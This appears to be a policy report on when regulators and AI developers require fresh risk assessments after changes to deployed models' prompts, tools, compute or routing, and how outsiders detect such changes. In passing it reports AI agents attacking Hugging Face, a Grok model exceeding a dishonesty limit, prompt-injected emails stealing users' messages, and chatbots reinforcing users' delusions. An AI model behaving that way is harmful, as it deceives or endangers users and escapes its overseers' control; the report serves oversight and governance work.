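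Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reports that Meta refused to sign.

### The case for acceptable risk

Before it releases a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. Under Measure 7.2 the report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A signatory could write, for example, that the justification holds only if the model has no live internet access and uses at most five million tokens per task.

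Measure 7.6 requires an updated report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, such as through further training, "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute";
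- the model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new developments, such as better test methods, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

A new tool therefore calls for an updated report only if it materially changes what the model can do, tends to do or has access to. The Code doesn't set a numerical threshold for "material", a gap that Abraham and Bucknall criticise in other frameworks. But a signatory must define measurable risk tiers for the main risks and keep a safety margin below them, so it can set its own threshold.

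### From a light check to a full assessment

Measure 1.2 asks signatories to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. The evaluations can be automated tests and need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Its examples of trigger points include dates, stages of development, user access, inference compute and affordances. Prompt edits are not among them, though a signatory could add them.

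If the light tests, incident reports or monitoring of the released model raise concerns, the signatory widens the assessment or carries out a full one. In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most of the evaluations, so evaluating a change that needs all of them would take about a month.

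The timing depends on what caused the update. When a developer learns of a problem after release, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update its report. When the cause is a "deliberate change to a model" that the developer intends to release, it must finish both the full assessment and the updated report before release. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the change, and it may see the report only after users have the new version. The developer has five business days after its own sign-off to send the update, and can delay by up to 15 business days if it provides an interim report and the Office believes it is acting in good faith.

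Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months for their most capable models. They don't have to send one if they will release a more capable model within a month, if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed. The second exception lacks the word "materially", so read literally, it doesn't apply if the model's behaviour has changed even slightly since the last report.

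To use the third exception, a developer compares the two models on lightweight benchmarks and checks for known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk. The official text lists affordances among those differences. Zacherl's unofficial web edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), omits the word here, so a developer relying on it could overlook a new affordance such as a browser. Zacherl, a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, tells readers that the official version prevails.

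### Is a new system prompt a change to the model?

Under its second recital (an introductory statement of principle), the chapter applies only to providers of models, "not AI systems". Under the same recital, signatories are to consider the system architecture, other software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Whether a new prompt or routing rule is "a deliberate change to a model" therefore depends on whether the limit to models or the instruction to consider the surrounding system gets more weight.

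A developer can argue for the narrow reading from the structure of Measure 7.6. The list of grounds for an update separates changes to the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances from changes to the model's integration into AI systems, but the rule that the update must be finished before release mentions only changes to a model. The drafters could have added integrations if they had wanted the rule to cover them. On this reading, a prompt and a router are part of the product rather than the model, so a developer that changes them can update its report afterwards.

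The text gives more support to the broad reading. In the glossary, one model can have many versions, including versions "with access to different tools" or with different safeguards. An appendix lists model configurations among the sources of systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues also require the Model Report to include the system prompt, as part of the description of how the developer intends the model to operate. They ask signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A reading that let a developer connect a model to the internet before assessing it would serve that purpose poorly.

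The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) partly support both sides. The Commission treats a model as the same model from its main training run through all later development and use, and expects risk assessment throughout. This scope is broad, but the Commission's examples of development all involve the weights, such as compressing or merging them. The Commission is clearer that tools matter when it discusses exemptions. A provider that believes its model poses no systemic risk can ask for an exemption, and the Commission strongly advises it to include information such as the model's expected tool use. If the facts behind an exemption later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, so a company that won an exemption for a model without tools might have to do this when it adds a browser.

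On balance, a new tool or a larger compute limit is a change to the model in the Code's sense, since the Code lists both as ways a model's own characteristics can change. A system prompt probably counts too if it contains safety instructions or noticeably alters the model's propensities. Routing is harder to classify. Sending more requests to gpt-5-main alters neither that model nor gpt-5-thinking, so it looks more like a change in use. But OpenAI's biology monitor covered only gpt-5-thinking and its mini version, so a new routing rule could remove a safeguard from thousands of conversations. If that were material, OpenAI would have to update its report, but it could argue that it may change the routing before doing so.

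The broad reading is less burdensome than it seems. A developer would not need a month of tests before repairing a faulty prompt, because the duty to finish testing before release applies only if the change undermines the case for acceptable risk, and restoring the previous prompt doesn't.

Under either reading of "deliberate", the rule would not require an advance assessment of a change's unintended effects. xAI meant to release the code update of July 2025 but apparently did not mean to restore the old instructions, and Anthropic did not intend Claude Code to keep discarding its reasoning. Only a light check on every release, whatever its purpose, could have assessed these effects beforehand.

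### Three invented changes

Suppose a signatory edits its chatbot's system prompt to ask for a warmer, more playful tone. The model gains no skill or access, so the case for acceptable risk would usually still hold. The Code requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Tone matters most for manipulation, since a warmer chatbot may be more persuasive. A sensible response is to log the edit and rerun automated tests of manipulation and of how the model handles harmful requests. The edit would make the prompt in the Model Report out of date, but Measure 7.6 does not require an update for that alone.

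This result would be too lenient for a line like those in Grok's restored instructions, which also concerned tone. Even so, a repeat of the July posts might not call for an updated report. The Code mentions hateful content among the risks signatories should consider, but a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a chatbot can repeat slurs without those capabilities.

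Suppose the signatory gives the same chatbot a browser that uses people's logins. Measure 7.6 lists additional tools, so the remaining question is whether this one changes the risk materially, which depends on the earlier tests. Under the Code, developers should test a model with tools and scaffolds that match those they plan or are considering for it. If the developer tested dangerous capabilities with an equivalent browser, and its justification already assumes one, the old assessment may still hold. If it tested the model only in conversation, it should complete a full assessment before release, reusing whatever still applies. Passing would not show that the browser is safe in every respect. An injected email that steals one user's messages is a serious fault but falls well short of a large-scale cyberattack, so the developer would still need the injection tests that OpenAI and Anthropic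 ran on their own agents.

In the last case, the signatory raises the limit for an agent from five million to 50 million tokens per task. Suppose the agent solved 8% of a set of cyber tasks at the old limit, the developer's risk tier begins at 20%, and its safety margin is five points. If the gains are as steady as in AISI's tests and each doubling of the budget adds three points, a tenfold increase, which is about 3.3 doublings, adds ten:

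8% + 3.3 × 3 points ≈ 18%.

The agent would still be below the tier but inside the margin, so the justification would no longer hold. The developer should run the tests at 50 million tokens before raising the limit, because the forecast depends on the trend continuing. The Code gives developers reason to test at such budgets from the start, since their tests are meant to match the methods of people who might misuse the model, and those people may have a lot to spend.

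### When another company modifies the model

Measure 7.6 applies to developers that change their own models. Under a separate test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties only if its work significantly changes how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it carries, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification takes more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model.

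For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers often keep the amount of training compute secret. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company that doesn't know the figure uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

The European Commission intends this threshold to be high enough that most modifications will not reach it. A company whose modification reaches it usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the company, as the new provider, takes on all the systemic-risk duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*).

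A configuration change uses no training compute, so it can never reach the one-third threshold, even if a company connects a model to a browser, a code runner and a thousand mailboxes. An unusually powerful scaffold could still arguably count as a significant change in capabilities, because the threshold is a presumption and the Commission leaves room for individual cases. But the Commission's FAQ describes the threshold as the deciding test, and few companies would expect to become providers by writing a scaffold. The original developer therefore has to anticipate such products in its own assessment.

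A developer also cannot use the threshold to excuse a change to its own model. The European Commission treats the developer's own work as part of the same model's lifecycle, and applies different considerations when another company modifies the model.

### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act uses a third test for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The law regulates these systems as a whole, so it doesn't matter whether a prompt belongs to the model. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification.

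For example, suppose a recruitment system ranks applicants for a human to review, and the provider then lets it email rejections without that review. The provider has added one tool and used no training compute, but it has weakened the human oversight that the Act requires. The change would probably count as substantial unless the original assessment had covered it. Editing the prompt to make the rejection emails more polite would not count as a substantial change.

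| Test | Who or what it covers | What meets it | Can a new prompt or tool be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 7.6 of the Code | Signatories' models with systemic risk | A materially undermined case for acceptable risk | Yes |
| One-third threshold | Companies that modify another company's model | More than a third of the original training compute | No |
| Substantial modification | High-risk AI systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Yes |

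One product can fall under more than one of these rules. According to PPC Land, a provider that builds its own model into an AI system has both model and system duties. If the product is part of a very large platform, the Digital Services Act may also require an assessment of the new function.

### Industry's case for fewer updates

During drafting, companies objected to how often they would have to report and to how far the Code extended to AI systems. The Commission published the second draft on 19 December 2024 (Heuking, *The practical guide to general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A two-page response, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, argued that reporting every six months on whether developers followed their safety frameworks, and whether those frameworks were adequate, would take engineers away from safety work. It proposed updating Model Reports only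 after "major shifts in a model's risk profile".

The response is unsigned, but Germany's lobbying register shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). Others may have helped to write it.

Microsoft's argument about cost has some merit. If a model and its configuration have barely changed, the AI Office learns little from another report, and the people who write it could be testing something else. But a developer has to measure risk to know that it has shifted. A fixed date also helps to catch small changes that add up, as with ChatGPT agent, because the developer has to compare the current system with the last one it fully assessed.

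The final Code partly accommodated Microsoft's requests. Signatories review their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt them. The Code keeps six-monthly Model Reports for the most capable models, with the exceptions described above. Microsoft had also asked the drafters to limit the Code to measures that developers could carry out entirely at the model layer. The drafters did not adopt that limit, and the recital that excludes AI systems but includes system architecture seems to be a compromise between the two positions.

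Twelve trade associations called the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, welcomed the final version as simpler than the first drafts but called its assessment duties broad and vaguely worded. By then Microsoft was leaning towards signing, as its president indicated in CIO Insider's *Microsoft to Sign the EU's Code of Practice to Assist Businesses* (2025).

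### Enforcement

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office agreed to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties in full, including with fines.

The fact that the Commission has that power doesn't show that it has used it over an outdated Model Report. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a company has missed an update, because the full reports go to the AI Office. Signatories publish only summaries, and only if publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. For example, a user can see that a chatbot has gained a browser but not whether its developer finished a new assessment first.

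Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, would qualify if xAI offered it in the EU that month. Because the Commission treats later development as part of the same model's lifecycle, a company might argue that the 2027 deadline also covers a new tool added to such a model in 2026.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until the Court rules, a developer that treats a prompt edit as a change to its product rather than its model runs a legal risk but has an arguable case.

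## US state laws and the developers' own policies

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. None of the laws defines that phrase. Instead, large developers must explain in their safety policies how they decide whether a change is substantial.

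### One trigger in three laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer must publish a report before or when it releases the model. The basic report need only give contact details, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

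Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Developers can put all of this in a system card.

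These large developers must also publish a framework, a written policy for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The law requires the company to follow its framework, so it is bound by whatever test it writes there.

New York's RAISE Act originally required no such report. Lawmakers added the requirement, modelled on California's, when they amended the Act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same trigger and the same undefined phrase.

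Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common regulatory model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mainly adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

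| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The Illinois clause on reports has no start date, so the duty to report presumably begins when the Act takes effect. If so, Illinois will require reports on substantially modified models a year before it requires the framework that explains "substantially modified". This should matter little, because a developer large enough to need a framework in Illinois will usually need one in California already.

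All three laws also set duties on a regular schedule. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries could reveal a new tool that a company has given only to its own staff, but the public doesn't see them.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to renew a disclosure statement after a "material change" to the information in it. Adding a tool would not require renewal, because the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts.

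### Whether a tool, a prompt or more compute could qualify

The definitions in these laws support both a narrow and a broad reading. When calculating whether a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer must count the original training, later fine-tuning and "other material modifications". This suggests that lawmakers thought of modification as further training. They also defined "deploy" to include offering a model for "combination with other software", which treats a browser or a scaffold as separate from the model. On the narrow reading, a model is substantially modified only if its weights change.

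California and New York define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. A model connected to a browser fits that description. Configuration changes can also affect what the report has to contain. Giving a chatbot a browser may add new intended uses, and loosening a classifier may change the restrictions on use. The risk of an unsupervised cyberattack, one of the listed catastrophic risks, depends on which systems the model can access as well as on its knowledge.

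A new tool or a much higher compute limit could therefore qualify, but it would be hard to show that a developer had broken the law by adopting the narrow reading in its framework. An ordinary prompt edit is unlikely to qualify under either reading, though one that removes a main protection against catastrophic misuse might. xAI, for example, put Grok 4's refusal policy in its system prompt. More inference compute can't bring a smaller model under these laws, because only training compute counts toward the threshold.

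In August 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards, which sharply reduced fallbacks to another model. If Fable 5's training exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic had to decide whether the updated model was a substantially modified version of Fable 5, but the law gave no test for this. A framework that counted only new weights as a substantial modification would have excluded the update, even though it concerned biological weapons, one of the dangers the law is meant to address.

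Even when a change qualifies, the laws mainly require developers to publish a report, in which large developers summarise the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. If a developer's framework doesn't call for new tests after a change of tools, the developer can publish a new report without running any.

The duties are also limited to the company that trained the model. Companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's one-third threshold for modified models leaves a similar gap.

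### Triggers in the developers' policies

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies as they stood in December 2025. The table shows how five of them describe when a company must act or the measures it uses to judge risk.

| Policy | Wording | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | "Covered systems that cross this capability threshold" need safeguards before deployment | Measured capability |
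| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | A threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections" | Measured capability |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Levels at which, "absent mitigation measures", models or systems may pose heightened risk | Measured capability, without safeguards |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | "the extent to which frontier AI would uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Measured capability, judged by threat scenario |
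| xAI's Risk Management Framework | "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize" | Mostly benchmark scores |

A company learns that a model has crossed a capability threshold only by testing it, so it also needs a rule about when to test again. METR found provisions on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the twelve policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Seven companies' policies addressed how to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests. xAI's policy was in neither group.

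Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive new assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training computation with improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation. Elicitation means getting more out of a model through techniques such as improved prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic used elapsed time for the second trigger because it did not yet have a way to measure these improvements, which could therefore go unassessed for months.

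In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which centres on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. A report on overall risk can cover a new tool even if the developer has not retrained the model. But if reports come out at intervals, a tool released between two of them will be assessed before release only if something else triggers an assessment.

Some capability thresholds refer to tools. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in biology if, for example, it "can be connected to tools and equipment" to complete the full production of a biological threat without human intervention. The word "can" means that OpenAI should consider possible connections before anyone makes them. OpenAI therefore needs to reassess the rating only if new equipment lets the model do something the testers had not anticipated.

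### OpenAI's framework after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's 2025 framework also had a trigger for significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, such as major new features, if they meant its earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. This trigger is similar to the EU Code's rule on additional tools, and it required OpenAI itself to judge whether the reports still applied.

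In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began to rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the rewrite to Astra's approach to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. The rewrite could keep, narrow or drop the clause on deployment conditions, and OpenAI's later description of its practice is only indirect evidence of which it chose.

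OpenAI published that description, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". The 2025 clause also took access into account.

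However, the stages alone would not cover every new tool. A public chatbot that gains access to users' mailboxes is already in external deployment, so it does not move to another stage. OpenAI needs a separate trigger for assessing such a change, either in the rewritten framework or in its ordinary product reviews.

Some of the rules OpenAI adopted after the attack leave much less room for judgement. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, whether or not anyone considers the tool significant. The monitoring rule can be this simple partly because monitoring, once built, can run automatically, while a full reassessment takes weeks of skilled work.

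### Who decides, and what they publish

An internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm. According to the November post, decisions on whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed with" this group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. This wording seems to leave some discretion over which decisions go to the group.

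The decision on Astra shows how a capability trigger works in practice. OpenAI first announced that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On 1 September it reported in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and required stronger safeguards. Outsiders could see the conclusion and the definition it was based on. But OpenAI had not yet released Astra, so this was not a reassessment of a model already in use.

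Anthropic's tests for Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, are a documented case of a developer testing existing weights because the model gained new access. Anthropic tested resistance to prompt injection instead of repeating the whole assessment. The tests addressed the most obvious new danger, but they can't show whether browser access makes a model more useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

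OpenAI made the opposite decision for gpt-5-thinking-pro and relied on existing results instead of rerunning its safety tests. It published that judgement in the system card, so outsiders can examine and dispute the reasoning. The state laws require a developer to publish a report when it considers a change substantial, but it can decide that a change is minor without telling anyone.

### The case for leaving the decision to developers

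Developers make many changes, and few of them matter for catastrophic risk. The claude.ai team made more than 3,000 changes in one sprint in August 2026. A day of paperwork for each would have added up to about 13 years of work for one person. With that much paperwork, people would probably fill it in mechanically, and the few changes that deserved attention could get less scrutiny.

Developers also sometimes need to fix a prompt quickly, as xAI had to with Grok's in July 2025. This is a strong argument against requiring full tests before every edit, but a weaker one against the state laws, which let the developer publish its report at the same time as the release.

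A fixed definition might also fit future products badly. In its policy, as METR quotes it, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts". A law that listed browsers and code runners as significant tools in 2025 might not cover a more dangerous kind of tool two years later, while still requiring reports on well-understood browsers.

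But discretion lets the company that wants to release a product decide whether the product needs a new assessment, and that company usually holds most of the evidence. If its managers have promised customers a new tool by Friday, they have a reason to call the change minor, and even honest staff may give the schedule too much weight.

The penalties may make this problem worse. In New York and Illinois, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including for failing to follow its own framework. Violations are easier to detect when a framework has a precise test for substantial changes, so the penalties may encourage companies to keep their tests vague. For example, outsiders could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded xAI's limit on dishonesty because the limit was a number. The penalties are also small, since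 $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

The yearly audit in Illinois addresses part of the conflict of interest. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents independent verification as the law's main advance on earlier laws, which rely on developers' own documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the developer has published and other materials it reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

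An auditor could take a random sample of a year's changes and check how staff had classified each one. This would work only if the developer had kept a record of its changes, which the Act doesn't expressly require. Because the auditor assesses whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, a developer could pass by faithfully applying a weak test. Since audits are annual, the auditor might not examine a new tool until many months after its release.

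California lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address the concerns of the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law does require officials to review its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the list does not include "substantially modified". New York's Act gives its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. If that power extends to undefined terms, the department could set a common test for substantial changes and say whether new tools count.

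## Proposals for matching the test to the change

State laws let each developer decide what counts as a substantial change, and the EU's test depends on the undefined word "material". Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing such words with three measurable triggers, each with its own obligation. Their proposal builds on a survey of how well outsiders can follow changes today.

### What companies disclose about changes

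The survey covers nine developers that offer their own models through an API and seven hosts, such as Together AI, that run other companies' models. One rater answered 29 questions about each developer and four about each host, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests is the one in the published evaluation. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't list which dated version OpenAI tested.

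These scores measure what companies publish, so a company with a low score may keep excellent internal records. Only one rater assigned the scores, so a gap of a point or two between companies means little. The finding that no developer offers a way to match a system to its evaluation is more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

Replicate, which hosts models, labels each version with a content hash, a code calculated from the version's files that changes if they do. An evaluator who records the hash can later check whether the same version is running. A chatbot company could solve part of the problem this way, but its hash would have to cover the system prompt, classifiers and routing rules as well as the weights.

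### Three triggers

The capability trigger applies when a change shifts benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduces a dangerous capability. The developer must then fully re-evaluate the system.

The drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount, for instance because the model follows a required output format less reliably. The developer then updates its documentation.

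The component trigger applies to any change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tool access, compute budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). The developer has to log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger spares developers from judging whether a change is important. But they still have to know about the change, and xAI apparently did not know that its July 2025 code update had restored Grok's old instructions. The list of components also omits the scaffold, so the trigger may not cover Claude Code's caching bug.

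A developer has to run the benchmarks after a change to find out whether the capability trigger applies, so in practice the proposal requires a light test of every change. Such a test may need thousands of tasks to detect small losses, as the Claude Code calculation showed.

Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter. Those choices affect which changes trigger a re-evaluation. If the threshold were a drop of five percentage points in harmless responses, removing Fable 5.1's system prompt would not trigger one, because the score fell by 4.86 points, even though the failure rate rose about elevenfold. A threshold based on the ratio of failure rates would catch that change, but one set at a doubling would also trigger a re-evaluation when failures rose from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

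They also acknowledge that developers may optimise for the reference tests while behaviour changes in ways those tests don't measure. They suggest rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones, and expect this to reduce the problem but not end it. Scores on new and old tests can't be compared, so a developer who rotates tests would have to keep the previous version of the system available and run it on the new test too.

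### How outsiders detect a change

Someone outside the company can ask the same questions repeatedly and test whether the answers have shifted. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduce the question to the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the chances that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers average them over two batches of requests and calculate

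S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where n is the number of different tokens seen, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later batches. A permutation test then shows whether S is unusually large. It pools the two batches, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as high. If this almost never happens, the system has probably changed.

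In controlled tests, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (places where a provider offers a particular model) for more than four months. They used a stricter rule, which required S to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

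Finding out what had changed was harder. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial difference in how the tokenizer displayed its output. A detected change gives testers a reason to look more closely, but the cause could be a harmless software update or a removed safeguard.

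Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The group's later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's text output. It searches for prompts on which two first words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model can change which one it produces. The researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different model.

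Both methods work on APIs. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) monitored chatbots as ordinary users see them. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked each of five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of the same 40 US presidential actions and 15 imagined reforms. Three of the services changed during the month.

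Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days it gave August. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it scored the presidential actions as neutral about twice as often. Vasilyev calculated the difference in comment length for all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29, and fewer than one in 10,000 produced a difference as large. The longer comments also disappeared on 22 September, the only day between the first and last of those six days when the model gave January again, so gradual drift is an unlikely explanation.

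After Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface on 27 September, the chatbot's comments became three to four times as long, and its confidence in its scores for presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Mistral had announced the new interface in its release notes but did not state which model ran behind it.

Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral judgements on five days between 15 and 21 September. At maximum effort, 14.3% of its scores for presidential actions were zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before 22 September. Vasilyev had picked out the five days after seeing the data, so he instead compared results before and after an outside event, the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Eleven of the 12 measures still differed significantly.

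Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and the cause of the pattern is unknown. Different weights, a routing change or an unpublished instruction could all produce it. Identifying the cause would require Anthropic's own log of changes, which the component trigger would make public. The scores also do not show whether the model became less safe, since a model that judges presidents more cautiously may handle harmful requests as before. Checking for a change in safety would require a separate test.

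Contracts may also discourage this kind of monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader bans on using the service to compete. They propose a legal safe harbour for people who test in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

### When the chatbot and the API differ

Monitoring the API is a poor substitute for monitoring the chatbot if the two behave differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half on the website and half through API versions OpenAI provides for evaluating the chatbot's models. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Human graders rated the replies for bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and good behaviour, such as suggesting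 outside help.

ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, and it referred users to help 40 times as often on the website. ChatGPT-5 behaved better through the API, though the gap was smaller. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per condition.

The API version of ChatGPT-5 also changed over time, from about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August 2025 to roughly the reverse by early October. Kirgis and colleagues present this as a warning about undisclosed updates, but OpenAI's 3 October update for users in distress may explain much of the reversal. If so, the testers detected an improvement that OpenAI documented later that month.

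Web search can also make the two versions perform differently, because a chatbot may search by default while a bare API call does not. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that models answered 89–97% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news correctly with search and 51–61% without it. A developer or outsider who wants to track a chatbot needs to test the chatbot itself, as Scarso and colleagues' results for Grok also suggest.

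### Testing the strongest configuration in advance

A developer can test in advance the most capable configuration that it or its users could plausibly build. Later changes within the tested range need no new capability test.

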